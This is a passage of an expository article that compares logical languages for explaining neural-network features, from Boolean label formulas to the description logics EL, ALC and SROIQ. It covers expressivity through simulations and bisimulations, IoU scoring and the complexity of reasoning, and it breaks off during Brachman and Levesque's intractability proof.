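# Expressivity and tractability in logical languages for explaining model features

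## Background: explaining a feature with a logical expression

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks work internally, including what those numbers respond to. One method is to look for a logical expression that is true of the inputs on which a given number is high and false of the others. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) applied this method to a network that recognises scenes and obtained "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one of its units.

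A method's explanation language is the set of expressions it may return. The smallest such language contains only single labels, such as "water", and is the one used by Network Dissection, an earlier method. Other languages add AND, OR and NOT, and some can also describe relations between objects, such as "contains a wheel". Expressivity concerns which sets of inputs a language can describe and which inputs it can distinguish. A task is tractable if a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of its input. More expressive languages often make tasks less tractable, but there are important exceptions.

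### Features and thresholds

A feature is a single internal quantity of a network, and its activation is the value it takes on a particular input. The simplest feature is a neuron. In image networks, a feature can be a channel, which applies the same small filter at every position and so produces a grid of values. A feature can also be a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons. Other features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activity using a few elements from a large learned dictionary. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats all of these alike because each assigns a number to an input. It also distinguishes input-based explanations, which describe the inputs that activate a feature, from output-based ones, which describe the feature's effect on the network's output. Logical expressions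 of the kind above are input-based, so two features that respond to the same inputs get the same expression even if they affect the output differently.

An expression is true or false, but an activation can take any value, so researchers choose a threshold and count the feature as firing wherever its activation exceeds it. They use a probing dataset, a collection of annotated inputs used only for studying the network. For images, they usually compare the feature with the expression at each location, which *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) defines as a pair of one sample in the dataset and one position (a pixel) in that sample. A channel's grid is coarser than the image, so Mu and Andreas stretched it to the size of the annotation by interpolating between neighbouring values before setting thresholds. They chose a separate threshold for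 each neuron so that its activation exceeded the threshold at 0.5% of all locations. For a network that compares pairs of sentences, they counted any activation above zero as firing.

The choice of threshold affects what an expression has to explain. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, tried three rules on whole images. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 12 and some image gives it an activation of 3. The first rule counts images at or above half the maximum as firing and all others as not firing, so this image counts as not firing. The second rule keeps the same firing group but counts only images with an activation of exactly zero as not firing, so this image drops out of the analysis. The third rule counts every image above zero as firing, including this one. An expression that is right under one rule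 can therefore be wrong under another for the same neuron. A single cut-off also ignores any difference between moderate and very high activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) replaces it with bounded activation ranges, so that one neuron can have several explanations.

### Measuring how well an expression matches

Let $N$ be the set of locations where the feature fires and $M$ the set where the expression is true. A perfect explanation would make the two sets equal. Real explanations fall short of this, and three ratios measure by how much:

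- Recall is the share of firing locations that the expression covers, $|N \cap M| / |N|$.
- Precision is the share of covered locations where the feature fires, $|N \cap M| / |M|$.
- Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of locations in both sets divided by the number in at least one, $|N \cap M| / |N \cup M|$.

An invented case shows how they differ. A dataset has 20,000 locations, and a feature fires at 100 of them, the top 0.5%. The expression "water OR river" is true at 80 locations, and 60 of these are among the 100. Recall is 60/100, or 0.6, and precision is 60/80, or 0.75. The union contains 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 locations, so IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. The three ratios obey the identity

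$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1,$$

and it follows that IoU can never exceed the lower of the other two.

Plain accuracy, the share of all locations where the feature and the expression agree, would be a poor substitute for IoU because the feature is inactive almost everywhere. The expression differs from the feature at 40 missed locations and 20 surplus ones, so its accuracy is 99.7%. An expression that is false everywhere would still have an accuracy of 99.5%, though its IoU would be zero.

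Recall alone doesn't penalize an explanation for being too broad, and precision alone doesn't penalize one for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as "pet", even though it includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Dog" has a precision of 1 even though it misses the cat. IoU penalizes both errors, and is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 only for "pet".

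*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* warns that a longer formula can raise IoU artificially, which matters when comparing languages. In the invented case, we could add "OR boat", where "boat" is true at ten locations outside the original 80 and the feature fires at only four of them. The overlap grows from 60 to 64 and the union from 120 to 126, so IoU rises from 0.5 to 0.508, even though "boat" is wrong at six of the ten new locations. In general, an added label raises IoU whenever its ratio of new hits to new errors exceeds the current IoU. When the current IoU is low, almost any label that sometimes coincides with the feature will raise it.

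### Examples, vocabulary and background knowledge

A second tradition starts from lists of examples instead of overlapping regions. Positive examples are inputs where the feature fires, and negative examples are inputs where it does not. An expression fits if it is true of every positive example and no negative one. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2025) uses this standard, which is stricter than scoring by a ratio. In the invented case, "water OR river" does not fit because it makes 60 errors. If every location counts as either positive or negative, and the feature fires somewhere, an expression fits exactly when its IoU is 1.

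Any explanation language has a vocabulary of basic names and a set of constructors, such as AND, OR and NOT, which build larger expressions from smaller ones. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) divides the names into those for individuals (this image, that region), concepts (river, dog) and roles, which are relations between two individuals (contains, is left of). Description logics, a family of logics for describing classes of objects by their properties and relations, add constructors such as "some" and "all" that follow a relation from one object to others. The size of an expression is the number of names and constructors in it. Funk and colleagues count "all *r*" as one unit, so they assign size 4 to "everything it is related to by *r* is A or B", with one unit each for "all *r*", OR, A and B.

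Annotations seldom record everything that is true of an input. Someone who labels a region "river" may not also label it "body of water". A knowledge base can fill such gaps. Its TBox, or terminological part, holds general statements, such as "every river is a body of water"; a set of such statements is also called an ontology. Its ABox, or assertional part, holds facts about individuals, such as "region 7 is a river". From the two together, a program can infer that region 7 is a body of water. Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Description Logic*, compare the TBox to a database schema and the ABox to the data. Concept induction uses such background knowledge to search for an expression that separates positive from negative examples. Dalal and colleagues gave their system a hierarchy of about two million classes for this purpose.

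Background knowledge also complicates the meaning of a missing label. In the setting of Funk and colleagues, each example has a complete description, so "NOT river" is true wherever the label "river" is absent. With a knowledge base, the label may be missing only because nobody recorded it, and the region could still be a river. Dalal and colleagues therefore require that the expression follow from the knowledge base for each positive example and not follow for any negative one, which is weaker than requiring a proof that it is false of the negatives.

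### How long an answer takes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory they require as the input grows, usually on the worst input of each size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, for instance $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps on an input of size $n$. Doubling the input then multiplies the running time by about four or eight, and the algorithm tends to finish in a reasonable time even on large inputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take very long.

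In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all groups. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

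PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. The hardest of them may take exponential time, and no quick way is known to check even a "yes" answer. ExpTime is the class of problems solvable in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$. The hardest of these provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so every correct program will be slow on some inputs. Each of the four classes contains the one before it. A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer on every input in finite time, and someone waiting for an answer cannot tell whether it will ever come. The standard example is deciding whether a given program will eventually stop.

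Undecidability has been a practical concern for designers of knowledge bases. An early system, KRYPTON, accepted arbitrary formulas of first-order logic (the general logic of "for all" and "there exists") as facts about individuals. According to a handbook chapter by Baader, Horrocks and Sattler, reasoning with these facts was slow and could run forever. Modern description logic systems restrict the facts users can enter and always return a correct answer in finite time.

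These classes describe worst cases, so useful software can exist even for problems in a hard class. Fortnow argues in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up, because current tools often solve or approximate practical instances well. SAT solvers, which are among the most important of these tools, look for values of true and false that make a Boolean formula true. Funk and colleagues use one to search for explanations.

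We can also no longer presume that every NP-complete problem takes exponential time. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, in which the formula is an AND of clauses and each clause an OR of three variables or their negations, needs $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), in which the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The new running time is still far from polynomial, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm does not improve the running time for other NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman. The algorithm also makes no practical difference for 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every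 input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any memory can hold.

### Describing, finding and checking

For every explanation language, we can ask which behaviours it can describe, which of those descriptions an algorithm can find, and which a person can check.

Funk and colleagues give a small example in which a language is too weak to separate positive examples from negative ones. The expression "everything it is related to by *r* is A or B" separates their two positive examples from their one negative example. In a language with only AND and "some", no expression of any length does this, so more computing time would not help.

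Finding a formula is hard because the number of candidates grows rapidly with formula length. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concept names for their images. If a formula adds one new name at a time with one of three connectives, there are about 3.7 million ways to write a formula with two names and about 12 billion with three. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring every candidate in Mu and Andreas's setting would take $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. For any fixed maximum length, the number of candidates is polynomial in the vocabulary size, so a task can count as tractable in theory and still be infeasible in practice.

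Checking whether an expression is true of a fully described example takes polynomial time for all the constructors mentioned so far. Establishing what follows from a knowledge base is harder, and the difficulty depends on what kinds of general statements the TBox allows, as *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* notes. No calculation on the probing dataset can settle whether the expression also holds on inputs outside it.

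A language can become more expressive without its computational problems moving to a harder complexity class. Funk and colleagues start from a language whose only constructor is "some" and add AND, OR, NOT and "all" in any combination. The larger languages can describe more, but in each of them, deciding whether any expression below a given size fits the examples is NP-complete, and testing a single expression still takes polynomial time. By contrast, KRYPTON's less restricted language for facts meant that its users were not guaranteed an answer.

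A larger language can make it easier to decide whether any formula fits the examples exactly. Suppose formulas can combine labels with AND, OR and NOT and can be any length. An exact fit then exists if and only if no positive example has the same labels as a negative one, which a computer can test by comparing the examples pair by pair. Joining complete descriptions of the positive examples with OR gives such a formula, but it may be as long as the data and of little use to a reader. A length limit makes the language smaller but rules out this shortcut, so the computer has to search through combinations of labels again.

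## What each language can and cannot say

Suppose a channel in an image network fires on pictures of a person riding a bicycle. We can use this feature to compare explanation languages, from single labels up to SROIQ, the description logic behind OWL 2. The World Wide Web Consortium standardised OWL 2, a version of the Web Ontology Language, in 2009. For simplicity, each input is a whole image, and an explanation must be true of the images where the channel fires and false of all others.

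### Labels and Boolean formulas

A label such as "bicycle" describes the set of images that show a bicycle. A method that can only use single labels has to choose one of these sets, even when the feature responds to something broader. Mu and Andreas found that the best single label for one unit was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten labels raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, but not to football fields.

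The Boolean constructors correspond to set operations. "C AND D" describes the intersection of the sets for C and D, "C OR D" their union, and "NOT C" everything outside the set for C. Three labels on their own describe three sets. Combining them with AND gives up to eight sets, counting the set of all images, and combining them with AND, OR and NOT gives up to 256.

A language with only AND cannot express alternatives. Suppose the feature also fires for motorcycles, and three images have the labels {person, bicycle}, {person, motorcycle} and {person}. A conjunction that is true of the first two images can use only the label they share, "person", so it is also true of the third. With OR, the formula "person AND (bicycle OR motorcycle)" is true of the first two images but not the third.

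Boolean formulas cannot distinguish an image of someone riding a bicycle from one of someone standing beside it if the vocabulary contains only object labels. Both images have the labels "person" and "bicycle". A formula's value depends only on which labels are true, so even a long formula has the same value on two images with the same labels. Adding labels such as "road" or "helmet" to the formula might raise IoU because they often accompany riding, but the formula would still be wrong for a person in a helmet standing beside a bicycle at the roadside.

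Even the single-label language would be sufficient if we added a label "riding a bicycle", but we would also need labels for riding a horse, pushing a bicycle and every other combination that might matter. Description logics build these combinations from separate names for objects and relations.

### EL and the relations between objects

In a description logic, the individuals include the objects in an image as well as the image itself. An interpretation is a complete description of a situation. It consists of a set of individuals, a subset of them for each concept name, and a set of ordered pairs for each role name. Our two images become two small scenes:

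- In the riding scene, image $i_1$ contains person $p_1$ and bicycle $b_1$, and $p_1$ rides $b_1$.
- In the standing scene, image $i_2$ contains person $p_2$ and bicycle $b_2$, and $p_2$ is beside $b_2$.

EL is the description logic with AND and "some". Its grammar is

$$C, D ::= A \mid \top \mid \exists r.C \mid C \sqcap D.$$

Here $A$ can be any concept name and $r$ any role name. The symbol $\top$ describes all individuals, and $C \sqcap D$ is the usual notation for "C AND D". The expression $\exists r.C$, read "related by $r$ to some C", describes the individuals that have at least one $r$-link to an individual in C. The bicycle feature has the explanation

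$$\exists \textit{contains}.(\textit{Person} \sqcap \exists \textit{rides}.\textit{Bicycle}).$$

We evaluate it from the inside out. *Bicycle* describes $\{b_1, b_2\}$. Only $p_1$ rides one of these, so $\exists \textit{rides}.\textit{Bicycle}$ describes $\{p_1\}$, and so does its intersection with *Person*. Only $i_1$ contains $p_1$, so the whole expression is true of the riding image and false of the standing one.

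An EL expression can also be drawn as a pattern, in this case an image linked to a person who is linked to a bicycle. The expression is true of an individual exactly when the pattern can be matched to the scene starting from that individual. Two parts of the pattern may match the same object, so "contains a person who wears a helmet AND contains a person who rides a bicycle" is true of an image with a single helmeted cyclist.

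The precise form of this matching is a simulation, and it also provides a way to prove what EL cannot express. A simulation from one scene to another is a set of pairs $(d, e)$, with $d$ from the first scene and $e$ from the second, that meets two conditions:

1. Every concept name true of $d$ is also true of $e$.
2. Whenever $d$ has an $r$-link to some $d'$, $e$ has an $r$-link to some $e'$ such that $(d', e')$ is also in the set.

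If a simulation contains $(d, e)$, every EL expression true of $d$ is true of $e$. The first condition guarantees this for concept names, the second extends it to "some", and AND adds no difficulty. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2023) states the link between patterns and simulations as a lemma and uses it to compare EL expressions with each other.

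Adding facts to a scene can never make a true EL expression false, because there is a simulation from the original scene to the enlarged one. If annotators overlook an object, an EL explanation may miss an image it should cover, but it will not cover an image it shouldn't. EL therefore cannot express that something is absent.

Suppose a feature fires only when every person in the image wears a helmet. In a positive image $i_3$, the only person, $p_3$, wears helmet $h_3$. In a negative image $i_4$, person $p_4$ wears helmet $h_4$ and person $p_5$ has no helmet. The pairs $(i_3, i_4)$, $(p_3, p_4)$ and $(h_3, h_4)$ form a simulation, so every EL expression true of the positive image is also true of the negative one.

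Combining whole EL expressions with AND, OR and NOT would not separate $i_3$ from $i_4$ either. There is also a simulation from $i_4$ to $i_3$, which pairs both people in $i_4$ with $p_3$ and $h_4$ with $h_3$. The bareheaded $p_5$ can be paired with $p_3$ because a simulation allows the second individual to have more properties than the first. The two images therefore satisfy the same EL expressions and the same Boolean combinations of them. To separate the images, a language needs negation inside "some" or a constructor for "all".

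EL also lacks OR, and simulations alone do not explain this. Lutz, Piro and Wolter (2011), in *Description Logic TBoxes*, use a second construction, the product of two scenes. Each individual in the product is a pair with one member from each scene. A concept name is true of a pair if it is true of both members, and one pair has an $r$-link to another if each of its members has an $r$-link to the corresponding member of the other pair. If an EL expression is true of one individual in each scene, it is also true of the pair they form.

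Suppose one image contains only a bicycle and another only a motorcycle. "Contains a bicycle OR contains a motorcycle" is true of both images. In the product, however, the pair of images contains only the pair (bicycle, motorcycle), which is neither a bicycle nor a motorcycle. The disjunction is false there, so no EL expression is equivalent to it. Lutz and colleagues prove that a first-order formula about one individual has an equivalent in EL if and only if simulations and products both preserve its truth.

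### ALC and bisimulation

ALC adds OR, NOT and "all":

$$C, D ::= \top \mid \bot \mid A \mid \neg C \mid C \sqcap D \mid C \sqcup D \mid \exists r.C \mid \forall r.C.$$

Here $\bot$ describes the empty set, $\neg C$ is NOT, and $C \sqcup D$ is OR. The expression $\forall r.C$ describes the individuals whose $r$-links all lead to individuals in C. It has the same meaning as $\neg \exists r.\neg C$, "has no $r$-link to anything outside C". The helmet feature now has the explanation

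$$\forall \textit{contains}.(\neg \textit{Person} \sqcup \exists \textit{wears}.\textit{Helmet}),$$

which requires everything in the image to be either something other than a person or a wearer of a helmet.

This expression is also true of an empty street, because "all" holds of any individual that has no links of the relevant kind. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) warns that people often forget this. If the feature does not activate on empty streets, we need to add "AND contains some person".

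In a similar example from Funk and colleagues, the ALC expression $\forall r.(A \sqcup B)$ ("everything it is related to by $r$ is A or B") fits the data and no EL expression does. They note that no shorter ALC expression fits. A simpler case of our own shows why EL can fail on such data. Suppose the first positive example has one $r$-link, to an A, and the second has one $r$-link, to a B. The negative example has three $r$-links, to an A, to a B and to something that is neither. The first positive example has a simulation to the negative one, because its single link has a counterpart there, so any EL expression that accepts the first positive example also accepts the negative one. In contrast, $\forall r.(A \sqcup B)$ accepts both positive examples and rejects the negative one because of its third link.

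To prove that ALC cannot distinguish two individuals, we need a stricter relation than a simulation. A bisimulation is a set of pairs $(d, e)$ that meets three conditions:

1. Exactly the same concept names are true of $d$ and $e$.
2. Each $r$-link from $d$ to some $d'$ has a counterpart from $e$ to some $e'$ such that $(d', e')$ is in the set.
3. Each $r$-link from $e$ to some $e'$ has a counterpart from $d$ to some $d'$ such that $(d', e')$ is in the set.

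If a bisimulation contains $(d, e)$, the same ALC expressions are true of $d$ and $e$. The argument for NOT and "all" depends on the symmetry of bisimulation. Symmetry also explains why ALC can separate the two helmet images, since the bareheaded $p_5$ would need a bareheaded counterpart in the positive image, which has none.

ALC cannot distinguish an image containing two people from one containing three if there are no other facts about any of them. Pairing the two images, and each person in the first with each person in the second, gives a bisimulation because every link has a counterpart in both directions. No ALC expression is therefore true of one image and false of the other, so a feature that fires when at least three people are present has no exact explanation in ALC with this vocabulary. Repeating "contains a person" three times does not express the condition, since one person satisfies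 all three copies. If the people had different labels, such as "cyclist", "driver" and "pedestrian", an ALC expression could require one of each, but that is a different condition from having any three people.

For annotated images, bisimulation tests exactly whether ALC can distinguish two individuals. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures*, state that two individuals satisfy the same ALC expressions if and only if they are bisimilar, provided that each individual has finitely many links. It follows that an exact ALC fit exists for lists of positive and negative examples if and only if no positive example is bisimilar to a negative one. When that condition holds, we can build the fit by choosing, for each pair, an expression that is true of the positive example and false of the negative one. We then join the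 expressions for each positive example with AND, and join the results with OR. This generalises the pairwise comparison of labels that settles the same question for Boolean formulas.

Bisimulations are used in proofs about expressivity and, according to *On Bisimulations for Description Logics* (2011), also to minimise interpretations and learn concepts from data.

### More expressions can fit the same examples

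ALC can describe more features than EL, but it can also leave more candidate explanations for the same data. *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki, 2024) illustrates this with the concept of an e-bike, "a bicycle that contains a battery". It gives one positive example and two negative ones such that every EL expression fitting all three is equivalent to this definition. In ALC, "a bicycle that does not contain a basket" also fits all three.

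More examples could rule out the basket, but in ALC there may be no finite set that rules out every alternative. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that, for a finite vocabulary, each EL expression has a finite set of examples that no other EL expression fits, up to logical equivalence. In ALC, the expression $\top$, which is true of everything, has no such set.

All examples of $\top$ are positive. In any finite set of them, each example either has a longest chain of $r$-links or has chains that go on forever, for instance around a loop. Let $n$ be a number larger than all the finite maximum lengths. ALC can express "the longest chain of $r$-links from here has exactly $n$ steps", which is false of every example in the set. Its negation therefore fits all of them, even though it is not equivalent to $\top$. If we add an example whose longest chain has $n$ steps, we can repeat the argument with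 a larger $n$.

### Counting, inverse roles and numbers

SROIQ extends ALC with several constructors. In the table, C can be any expression of the language.

| Constructor | Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least | $\geq n\, r.C$ | individuals with $r$-links to $n$ or more individuals in C | images containing at least three people |
| At most | $\leq n\, r.C$ | individuals with $r$-links to no more than $n$ individuals in C | images containing at most one bicycle |
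| Inverse role | $r^-$ | the role $r$ with every pair reversed | "is ridden by", from "rides" |
| Nominal | $\{a\}$ | the single individual named $a$ | the Eiffel Tower |
| Self | $\exists r.\textit{Self}$ | individuals with an $r$-link to themselves | people photographing themselves |

Letters in the names of description logics indicate such additions. Q stands for counting, I for inverse roles and O for nominals. S stands for ALC with transitive roles, and R for further statements about roles, such as that anyone who rides something also touches it. Krötzsch and colleagues describe SROIQ as one of the most expressive description logics in common use. Each addition can change how much computation reasoning takes.

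Counting distinguishes the image with two people from the one with three, since $\geq 3\, \textit{contains}.\textit{Person}$ is true only of the second. The corresponding version of bisimulation compares sets of links instead of single links. Any finite set of individuals that $d$ reaches by $r$ must match one to one with a set that $e$ reaches by $r$, and vice versa. The two images fail this condition because three people cannot be matched one to one with two.

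Inverse roles matter when a feature fires on part of an image. Suppose the channel fires at the bicycle itself, but only when someone is riding it. The explanation now has to be true of $b_1$ and false of $b_2$. In our scenes all links start at an image or a person, so neither bicycle has outgoing links. The two are therefore bisimilar, and ALC cannot separate them. Inverse roles let us write $\textit{Bicycle} \sqcap \exists \textit{rides}^-.\textit{Person}$, which separates them by following the link from the bicycle back to its rider.

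Even ALC with counting and inverse roles cannot express some simple conditions. Suppose two people in one image each ride their own bicycle, and two people in another image have swapped bicycles. In both images, each person rides exactly one bicycle and owns exactly one, and each bicycle has exactly one rider and one owner. If we pair the two images with each other, each person in one with each person in the other, and each bicycle in one with each bicycle in the other, the pairing meets every requirement of counting bisimulation in both directions of every role. No expression in this language is therefore true of one image and false of the other. First-order logic can distinguish the images because it can use a variable to state that the bicycle someone rides is the one they own.

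SROIQ also restricts how users can combine its constructors, to keep reasoning decidable. For example, users can declare the role "contains" transitive, so that an image containing a car that contains a passenger also contains the passenger. They then cannot use that role in counting expressions such as "contains at least three people", and need a second, non-transitive role for counting.

Numeric data requires a further extension, usually called a concrete domain, in which values such as numbers have a fixed meaning. OWL 2 supports such data types. *Robustness of Constraint Automata for Description Logics with Concrete Domains* (2026) uses a constructor of the form

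$$\exists v_1{:}p_1, \ldots, v_k{:}p_k.\ \Theta(v_1, \ldots, v_k).$$

Each $p_j$ is a path from the individual to a value. A path is either an attribute, such as *height*, or a role followed by an attribute, such as *rides* · *height*. The expression is true of the individual if we can choose one value along each path so that the chosen values satisfy the condition $\Theta$. For example, if $v_1$ is the value for *height*, $v_2$ is the value for *rides* · *height*, and the condition is $v_1 < v_2$, the expression describes people riding something taller than themselves. The choices along different paths are independent, so an expression that compares *contains* · *width* with *contains* · *height* may take the width from one object and the height from another.

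"All" and counting behave differently when a program reasons from a knowledge base instead of a complete scene. Krötzsch and colleagues point out that a list of facts does not rule out individuals it does not mention. If the only person listed for an image wears a helmet, the image might still contain another person without one, so "every person wears a helmet" does not follow unless the knowledge base also limits what the image can contain.

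Listing three people does not establish "at least three people" either. Description logics usually allow two names to refer to the same individual, so the knowledge base must include statements that the three are different. Researchers who use concept induction to explain a feature have to add such statements if they want these constructors to appear in the result. By contrast, "contains a person who rides a bicycle" follows directly from the listed facts.

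### Operators for words, positions and kinds

Research on neurons has mostly added particular operators to Boolean formulas instead of adopting a full description logic. Mu and Andreas added an operator called NEIGHBORS for their network that compares pairs of sentences. NEIGHBORS applied to a word is true if the sentence contains any of the five words closest to that word in GloVe, which represents words as points in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. The operator is shorthand for an OR of five words, so it doesn't let Boolean formulas describe anything new, but it is useful when formulas have a maximum length. Languages for text can also describe word order, which NEIGHBORS ignores.

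For images, Mu and Andreas used only AND, OR and NOT, leaving relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work. Their formulas apply to single pixels, and a pixel usually belongs to one object, so "person AND bicycle" is true almost nowhere, even in a picture of cyclists.

Researchers later tried three operators that combine information from different positions. They divided each image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells:

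- "A WITH B" is true of a cell where A holds if B holds anywhere in the same image.
- "A CLOSE TO B" is true of a cell where A holds if B holds within about two cells of it.
- "EXPAND A" is true of a cell if A holds there or in at least three adjacent cells.

WITH, CLOSE TO and EXPAND translate directly into description logic if we treat cells as individuals. WITH is $A \sqcap \exists \textit{sameImage}.B$, and CLOSE TO is $A \sqcap \exists \textit{near}.B$. EXPAND needs counting, because it is equivalent to $A \sqcup \geq 3\, \textit{adjacent}.A$. Unlike NEIGHBORS, these operators cannot be written as Boolean formulas, because their value at a cell depends on other cells.

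Spatial relations still do not reliably distinguish riding a bicycle from standing near one. "Person CLOSE TO bicycle" is true in both cases. ABOVE might do better because riders usually appear above their bicycles, but it would also be true of a person standing behind one. Spatial relations can be calculated from the annotated regions, but someone has to annotate "rides".

A hierarchy of concepts provides more general names without new annotations. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu linked the object labels of Broden, an annotated image dataset, to WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others. They marked a pixel as "animal" if it had the label of any kind of animal, such as "dog" or "cat". This increased the number of concepts from 672 to 1,177. In AlexNet, an early image network, more than half of the concepts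 that matched a neuron by IoU were ones the hierarchy had added.

Like NEIGHBORS, a concept added in this way is equivalent to an OR of existing labels. The equivalent Boolean formula would need to list every kind of animal in the dataset, so a search limited to three labels would never find it. The result also depends on the annotations, so pixels showing a lizard do not count as "animal" if the dataset has no label for lizards or any of their subtypes.

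### Graded activations and missing concepts

Every expression in these languages is either true or false of an input. An explanation that is true of two images therefore cannot explain why one activates a feature at 3 and the other at 12. Concrete domains allow an expression to compare numbers that describe the input, but the result is still true or false.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a feature's activations into ranges and explains each range with a separate formula. The formulas show roughly how the feature's response changes, but they can't distinguish between activations in the same range. Narrower ranges give more detail but require more formulas, each supported by fewer inputs.

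Concepts that are missing from the vocabulary cause a different problem. Mu and Andreas examined 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of these, the labels in the formula were not obviously related in meaning. One neuron was explained as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the images suggested that it detects vertical rails, which the dataset does not label. The formula lists things that have rails, so it may fail to predict the neuron's response to a fence or a prison cell, and a reader who sees only the formula might not guess what the neuron detects.

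Adding constructors does not make up for a missing name. If we remove "rides" and "is beside" from the vocabulary, the riding and standing scenes each consist only of an image containing a person and a bicycle. The two scenes then have the same structure, so even first-order logic cannot separate them. In general, a smaller vocabulary makes more individuals bisimilar, because they can differ on fewer names and links.

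Researchers sometimes restrict the vocabulary on purpose. Jung and colleagues imagine an online bookshop that wants to explain which books a customer likes. It could allow expressions about genre and language but exclude the author's age and gender. There may then be no expression that separates the liked books from the others, even if the full vocabulary has one. In *Open vocabulary compositional explanations for neuron alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin propose explaining neurons with formulas that aren't limited to a fixed list of labels.

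## What reasoning costs in each language

How much computation a language requires depends on what we do with its expressions. Take the explanation "contains a person who rides a bicycle". There are three tasks we may want to carry out:

- Evaluation starts from complete scenes and finds the images of which the expression is true.
- Subsumption compares two expressions. One subsumes another if, in every possible scene, it is true of everything the other is true of. "Contains a person who rides something" subsumes our explanation.
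- Instance checking starts from a list of facts and an ontology, and determines whether the expression must be true of a particular individual.

Evaluation considers one scene at a time, while subsumption and instance checking consider every scene compatible with what we know, usually infinitely many. An ontology narrows these down to the scenes that obey its statements. If it states that every bicycle is a vehicle, then "contains a person who rides a vehicle" also subsumes our explanation. If two explanations subsume each other, they are equivalent on all inputs, not only those in the probing dataset.

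### The effect of one added constructor

*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) showed how a small addition to a language can make subsumption intractable. *The Complexity of Concept Languages* (Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues, 1995) traces the systematic study of complexity in description logics to that result.

Brachman and Levesque start from a language called FL⁻, which has AND, "all", and a weak form of "some" that requires an $r$-link but sets no condition on where it leads. Their algorithm tests whether $a$ subsumes $b$ in three steps:

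1. Remove nested ANDs, so that each expression becomes a flat list of conditions.
2. Merge the "all" conditions for each role. For example, "all children are rich" and "all children are doctors" become "all children are rich doctors".
3. Look in $b$ for a match for each condition in $a$. A name or "has an $r$-link" needs an identical condition in $b$. For "all $r$ are C", $b$ must contain some condition "all $r$ are D", and the algorithm calls itself to check that C subsumes D.

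This takes time proportional to $n^2$ for expressions of length $n$. It works because the algorithm can check each condition in $a$ separately.

The language FL adds one constructor, RESTR, which narrows a role to links that lead to a particular kind of individual. Restricting "child" to males gives "son", so FL can express "all sons are lawyers". Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka (1991), in *Attributive concept descriptions with complements*, note that such conditions can be written equivalently with NOT and OR, here as "every child is either not male or a lawyer".

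Separate checks are no longer enough in FL. Suppose everything in an image that wears something is blue, and everything in it that wears only helmets is blue. Then everything in the image is blue. An object that wears something is blue by the first condition. An object that wears nothing is blue by the second, because it wears nothing that could break the rule "wears only helmets". Neither condition alone implies the conclusion, and a program has to consider both cases to find it.

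To prove that FL is intractable, Brachman and Levesque translate Boolean formulas into it. The clause "p OR NOT q" becomes an expression $E$, which an individual satisfies if every p it has an $r$-link to is also an A and it has an $r$-link to a q. The translated formula requires that if an individual $x$ has an $s$-link to something that has an $r$-link to an A or satisfies $E$, that thing is in B. Suppose $x$ has an $s$-link to an individual $y$ outside B. Then $y$ has no $r$-link to an A and does not satisfy $E$, so either $y$ has an $r$-link to a p or it has no $r$-link to a q. Reading "$y$ has an $r$-link to a p" as "p is true", and likewise for q, gives the original clause.

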